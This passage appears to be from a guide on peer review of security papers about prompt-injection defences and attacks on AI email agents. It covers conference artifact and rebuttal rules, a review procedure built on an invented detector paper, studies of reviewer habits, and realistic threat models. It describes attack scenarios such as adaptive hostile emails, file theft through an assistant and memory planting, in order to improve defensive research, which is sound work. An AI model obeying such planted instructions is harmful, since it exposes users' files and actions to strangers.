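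Reviewers may also have the authors' code and data, known as artifacts. USENIX requires authors to share these with reviewers or explain why they can't. For 2027, authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload them and can't change anything after that. IEEE S&P only encourages authors to share artifacts.

Attack code can specify the tested attacker more precisely than the paper does. It shows how many queries the attacker makes, whether he sees the defence's score and which parts of the inbox he can write to. If the threat model allows 20 emails but the code sends only one per case, a reviewer who reads the code will notice the difference even if the paper never mentions it.

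Some authors have good reasons to withhold attack code. In 2026, USENIX let authors withhold it so that nobody could misuse an attack before defences were in place. For 2027, it asks authors to show reviewers their artifacts if at all possible, even those they don't plan to publish. If authors can't show them, reviewers could ask for records of the test runs instead.

The possible decisions limit what authors can repair after review. USENIX abolished major revisions in 2026. Reviewers can now accept a paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that a shepherd approves the revised version. The shepherd is a committee member who oversees the final changes, which can include clarifications and an explicit discussion of limitations. In the 2027 schedule, authors have 12 days between the decision and the shepherd's deadline.

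That is enough time to add a missing sentence about what the attacker knows, but probably not to run new experiments with skilled attackers. A paper whose experiments don't match its threat model is therefore likely to be rejected. This is an inference from the schedule and the permitted changes, since USENIX has no explicit rule for such cases.

Narrowing a claim can also be a problem, even though it only changes the text. USENIX reserves shepherding for changes that reviewers expect are "highly unlikely to reduce their enthusiasm" for the paper. If a team has to replace "prevents prompt injection" with "stopped 196 of 200 fixed attacks", reviewers may no longer want to publish the paper.

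IEEE S&P only accepts or rejects papers, and a rejected paper can't be resubmitted until a year after its original submission. Papers that reach the second round get a rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviewers' questions. For 2027, authors may include new material only in an interactive rebuttal and only if the reviewers asked for it. If they add anything else, the conference rejects the paper immediately. A reviewer who wants results for an adaptive attacker therefore has to ask for them.

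IEEE S&P also publishes a short meta-review with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors can publish a response or revise the paper to remove a concern. Reviewers can use the meta-review to point out that a defence was tested only against fixed attacks, even if the authors leave this out of the abstract.

### A review in five steps

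The following unofficial procedure applies the advice in the earlier sections in a practical order. The example is an invented paper, "Securing Email Agents Against Prompt Injection", which presents a detector that removes suspicious emails before the agent reads them. The attacker is a stranger who knows how the detector works, adapts his texts and sends up to 50 emails. The paper excludes attachments and reports that 3 of 300 attacks (1%) succeeded.

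The reviewer starts with the specification, noting where the paper states the system, the attacker, the trust assumptions, the goals and the non-goals. If something is missing, she writes "unclear from text" instead of guessing. In this paper, she can't find what the attacker sees after he sends an email. It helps to check the specification before reading the results, because a reviewer who already knows about the 1% may imagine an attacker who makes that figure plausible.

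Next, she compares the specification with the title and abstract. The title refers to securing email agents, but the specification covers only the text of emails. Many invoices arrive as attachments, so a company that wants to protect a payment assistant could easily misunderstand the title. "Detecting Prompt Injection in Email Text" would be more accurate.

The third step is to compare the declared attacker with the one in the experiments. The reviewer can use the claim-to-test table for the payment check as a model and look for an experiment that tests each field. Here, the authors' code takes 300 texts from a public list and sends each one once. The attacker in the experiments therefore doesn't adapt and makes one try instead of 50. The 1% may be correct, but it applies to an attacker who reuses old texts.

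Whether such a mismatch undermines the claim depends on the kind of paper. If authors test a defence against a stronger attacker than they declare, its success still supports their claim. If they test an attack that needs a stronger attacker than they declare, the result doesn't show that the declared attacker could succeed. In the email paper, the authors claim to defend against the declared attacker but test a weaker one, so much of their claim has no experimental support.

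Fourth, the reviewer tests the exclusions. She looks for an excluded route by which an attacker with the declared powers could cause the same harm. For example, a stranger who can send an email can also attach a file to it. If the paper excludes attachments, the authors need to name another defence that checks them or state that their detector leaves this route open. The reviewer also checks whether the authors removed any successful attacks from the results because of an exclusion. If they did, the paper should report the figures with and without those attacks, as the FIDES paper does.

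Finally, she writes a question for the authors. She could write: "You allow the attacker 50 adaptive emails, but your code sends one fixed text per case. Did you test an adaptive attacker? If so, please report the results. If not, would you limit the claim to fixed attacks?" This is easier to act on than "The threat model is unconvincing." She should also tell them which answer would change her recommendation. The missing information about feedback and the broad title are easier to fix, so she can list them as smaller corrections.

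### What is known about reviewers' habits

In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a member of the program committee describes reviewing 20 papers, two of which the conference accepted. Many of the papers reported real vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. The reviewer blames most of the rejections on the lack of a clear research question, a defined threat model or a rigorous method, and says that many authors treated the threat model as "a formality rather than a foundation". The reviewer advises authors to stop if they notice that they are describing it in two vague sentences. The first version of the invented checker paper had this problem.

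This is one person's account, and it doesn't include a count of papers with poor threat models or separate the effect of that fault from the effects of others. Many of the papers used language models to find vulnerabilities, so the account may have little bearing on research on attacks against agents. Two acceptances out of 20 is also close to the conference's overall rate of about 13% (253 of 1,995 submissions). One of the two accepted papers had a thin scientific framing too, but the committee accepted it because the vulnerabilities it reported were considered serious enough.

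*Flawed, but like democracy we don’t have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people who had served on the program committees of leading security conferences. Twelve of them had also chaired a committee. The researchers had invited 70 people, chosen at random from 313 who had served at least twice between 2015 and 2019. Doupé presented the study again in a 2025 keynote at the CSET workshop, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*.

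Soneji and colleagues asked participants how they evaluate papers, and the participants named 16 criteria. Nineteen people mentioned novelty and nine mentioned correctness, but nobody named the threat model. Participants also listed 52 "red flags" that can lead to rejection, including failure to mention the attack model, excessive claims and unclear limitations. The researchers don't report how many people raised each red flag.

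Some participants may check the threat model when they judge correctness or the quality of the evaluation, so the missing criterion doesn't prove that they ignore it. But the interviews suggest that reviewers have no shared checklist, so authors can't assume that every reviewer will look for the same fields, or for a threat model at all. The interviews took place in 2019 and early 2020, before research on today's AI agents, and reviewers' habits may have changed since.

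One participant wanted reviewers to reward authors for stating their limitations rather than reject papers because of them. The same advice makes sense for non-goals. Authors who expect reviewers to treat every exclusion as a weakness have a reason to omit their non-goals, and reviewers then have to find the gaps themselves.

### What reviews of published papers have counted

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz and colleagues searched four security and four software engineering conferences and found more than 1,000 candidate papers. They kept the 72 that depended on a language model and concerned security or safety. Fifteen researchers then checked these papers for nine pitfalls.

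For each pitfall, they chose one of six labels: present, partly present, likely present, not present, not applicable or unclear from the text. "Partly present" meant that the pitfall affected only part of the work, and "likely present" meant that they saw strong signs of it but no proof. If they found a pitfall, they also recorded whether the paper discussed it. The table gives the number of papers labeled "present" for each pitfall and shows how the pitfall relates to a threat model.

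| Pitfall | Papers, out of 72 | Relation to the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from the internet that nobody checked for poisoning | 3 | Concerns attacks on the researchers' own data |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 8 | Can affect how researchers count successful attacks |
| Test data leaking into training data | 15 | None |
| Training on text from language models | 10 | None |
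| Reliance on irrelevant features | 4 | None |
| Input cut short because it is too long | 14 | None |
| A fixed or unsuitable prompt | 13 | Concerns the system tested |
| Findings extended to untested models | 14 | Concerns the systems a claim covers |
| Model not identified exactly | 53 | Concerns the system tested |

None of the nine pitfalls is a missing or unsuitable threat model, so a paper could avoid all nine without having a threat model. Three concern the system, but none concerns whether the authors describe their attacker, test the attacker they describe or list what they exclude.

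The paper gives both a count of 8 and a share of 15.3% for unchecked labels, but 15.3% would be 11 papers. The count fits the paper's other figures, so the percentage is probably a mistake. The 47.2% given in an earlier section for findings extended to untested models also includes 19 papers labeled "partly present" and one labeled "likely present".

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were present or likely present. This suggests that reviewers can't rely on authors to disclose their papers' weaknesses, although it doesn't show how often authors leave out non-goals.

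The study also shows how hard it is to judge papers consistently. Evertz and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.55, even though the reviewers had detailed written guidelines and had practised on a small set of papers. They settled most disagreements in pairs and took 25 of 648 ratings to a larger group. Conference reviewers who judge threat models without such guidelines will probably agree less often.

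An earlier study, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, including inappropriate threat models. Every paper had at least three. According to seminar notes, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security (Seminar 3.2)* (2024), more than half of the papers had problems with their threat models. That figure is second-hand, so authors should check it in the study before citing it. It covers unsuitable threat models, not missing ones, and the papers predate today's agents.

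The seminar notes mention a coding rule relevant to non-goals, which let the researchers mark a pitfall as "not present" if a paper's claims had been narrowed enough to avoid it. This rule is sensible for conference reviewers too, though they may still find a narrow claim too modest to publish.

### Rejecting a paper for an "unrealistic threat model"

Researchers disagree about how realistic an attacker should be, and reviewers have to apply their own view. USENIX asks about practicality but doesn't define it. Soneji and colleagues interviewed 21 people, and only three named practicality as a criterion, though "lacking real world applicability" was one of the red flags. One reviewer may therefore accept an attacker that leads another to reject the paper.

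An objection to a threat model is sound if the reviewer can name an ability the attacker needs, explain why the attacker wouldn't have it, and identify the claim that fails without it. Suppose an attack paper warns that any stranger can steal files through an email assistant, but the attacker in its experiment reads the assistant's tool calls after every email. A stranger normally can't see those calls, so the experiment doesn't support the warning. An objection is also sound if the attacker could get the files just as easily without the assistant.

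In a defence paper, an unrealistic attacker is more likely to be too weak than too strong. For example, a paper might include its detector's code but assume that attackers know nothing about it. If the abstract claims general protection, a reviewer can reasonably ask for tests against an attacker who has read the code.

It is much harder to justify rejecting a defence paper because its attacker is too strong, since a defence that stops a strong attacker also stops weaker ones. A reviewer can still question whether the defence is useful, because users may prefer a weaker one if protection against an unlikely attacker prevents the assistant from doing half its work. Authors can answer this objection by reporting how many tasks the assistant completes with the defence in place.

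The objection is a matter of taste if the paper claims no more than its experiments support and the reviewer only doubts that anyone would bother with the attack, or finds the scenario uninteresting. Two interviewees said that reviews should avoid subjective remarks, such as that an application isn't relevant. Another said that a review, like a paper, needs evidence for its claims. By that standard, a reviewer who calls a threat model unrealistic has to explain which part of it is wrong.

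Reviewers sometimes misunderstand the paper. Suppose the authors report 5,000 queries, and a reviewer objects that nobody could send a user 5,000 emails. The objection is wrong if the attacker made those queries on his own copy of the assistant and sent the user only one email. Authors can prevent this misunderstanding by listing practice queries and emails separately in the threat model, and they can cite that list in their rebuttal if a reviewer still objects.

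If the reviewer has understood the attacker correctly, the authors can show that the attacker's powers are available in practice. They can cite the flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which shows that a hostile document can plant instructions in an assistant's saved memory. Citing earlier papers that made the same assumption is a weaker answer, because those papers may have been unrealistic too.

Authors can also answer well by repeating the experiment without the disputed power. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time when the attacker sees the tool calls. If it still succeeds 40% of the time without them, the paper's warning remains serious. If the rate falls to zero, the reviewer was right, and the authors should withdraw that warning. Because of the rebuttal rules at IEEE S&P, it is important for the reviewer to ask for this experiment.

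If the authors have described their attacker clearly and limited their claims to that attacker, it is often better to let readers settle the remaining disagreement. At IEEE S&P, the committee can state in the meta-review that it considers the attacker unlikely, and the authors can publish a reply. Other researchers then get both the result and the objection to it.

### Whether threat-model rules improve papers

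None of the studies in this section tested whether a rule like USENIX's leads to better papers. Soneji and colleagues studied how reviewers work, and Evertz and colleagues didn't code threat models. The account from IEEE S&P describes papers at a conference that appears to have no such rule, so it can't show what difference a rule would make.

Researchers could test this by checking papers from before and after a conference introduced the rule, along with papers from the same years at a conference without one. Let u be the share of papers at the first conference in which the tested attacker matches the declared one, and let v be the same share at the second. A simple estimate of the rule's effect is

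(u after − u before) − (v after − v before)

Subtracting the change at the second conference removes improvements that happened across the whole field. The estimate is only reliable if the two conferences would otherwise have changed in the same way. Outsiders also can't see rejected submissions, so they would struggle to tell whether authors had started writing better threat models or reviewers had become stricter.

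Counting the papers that contain a section called "Threat model" is not enough to measure a rule's effect, because authors can satisfy the rule by adding a standard paragraph and leaving their experiments unchanged. Adding non-goals to USENIX's four items might likewise produce only longer lists of exclusions. But a list takes a few lines to write, and reviewers could compare its specific exclusions with the abstract.
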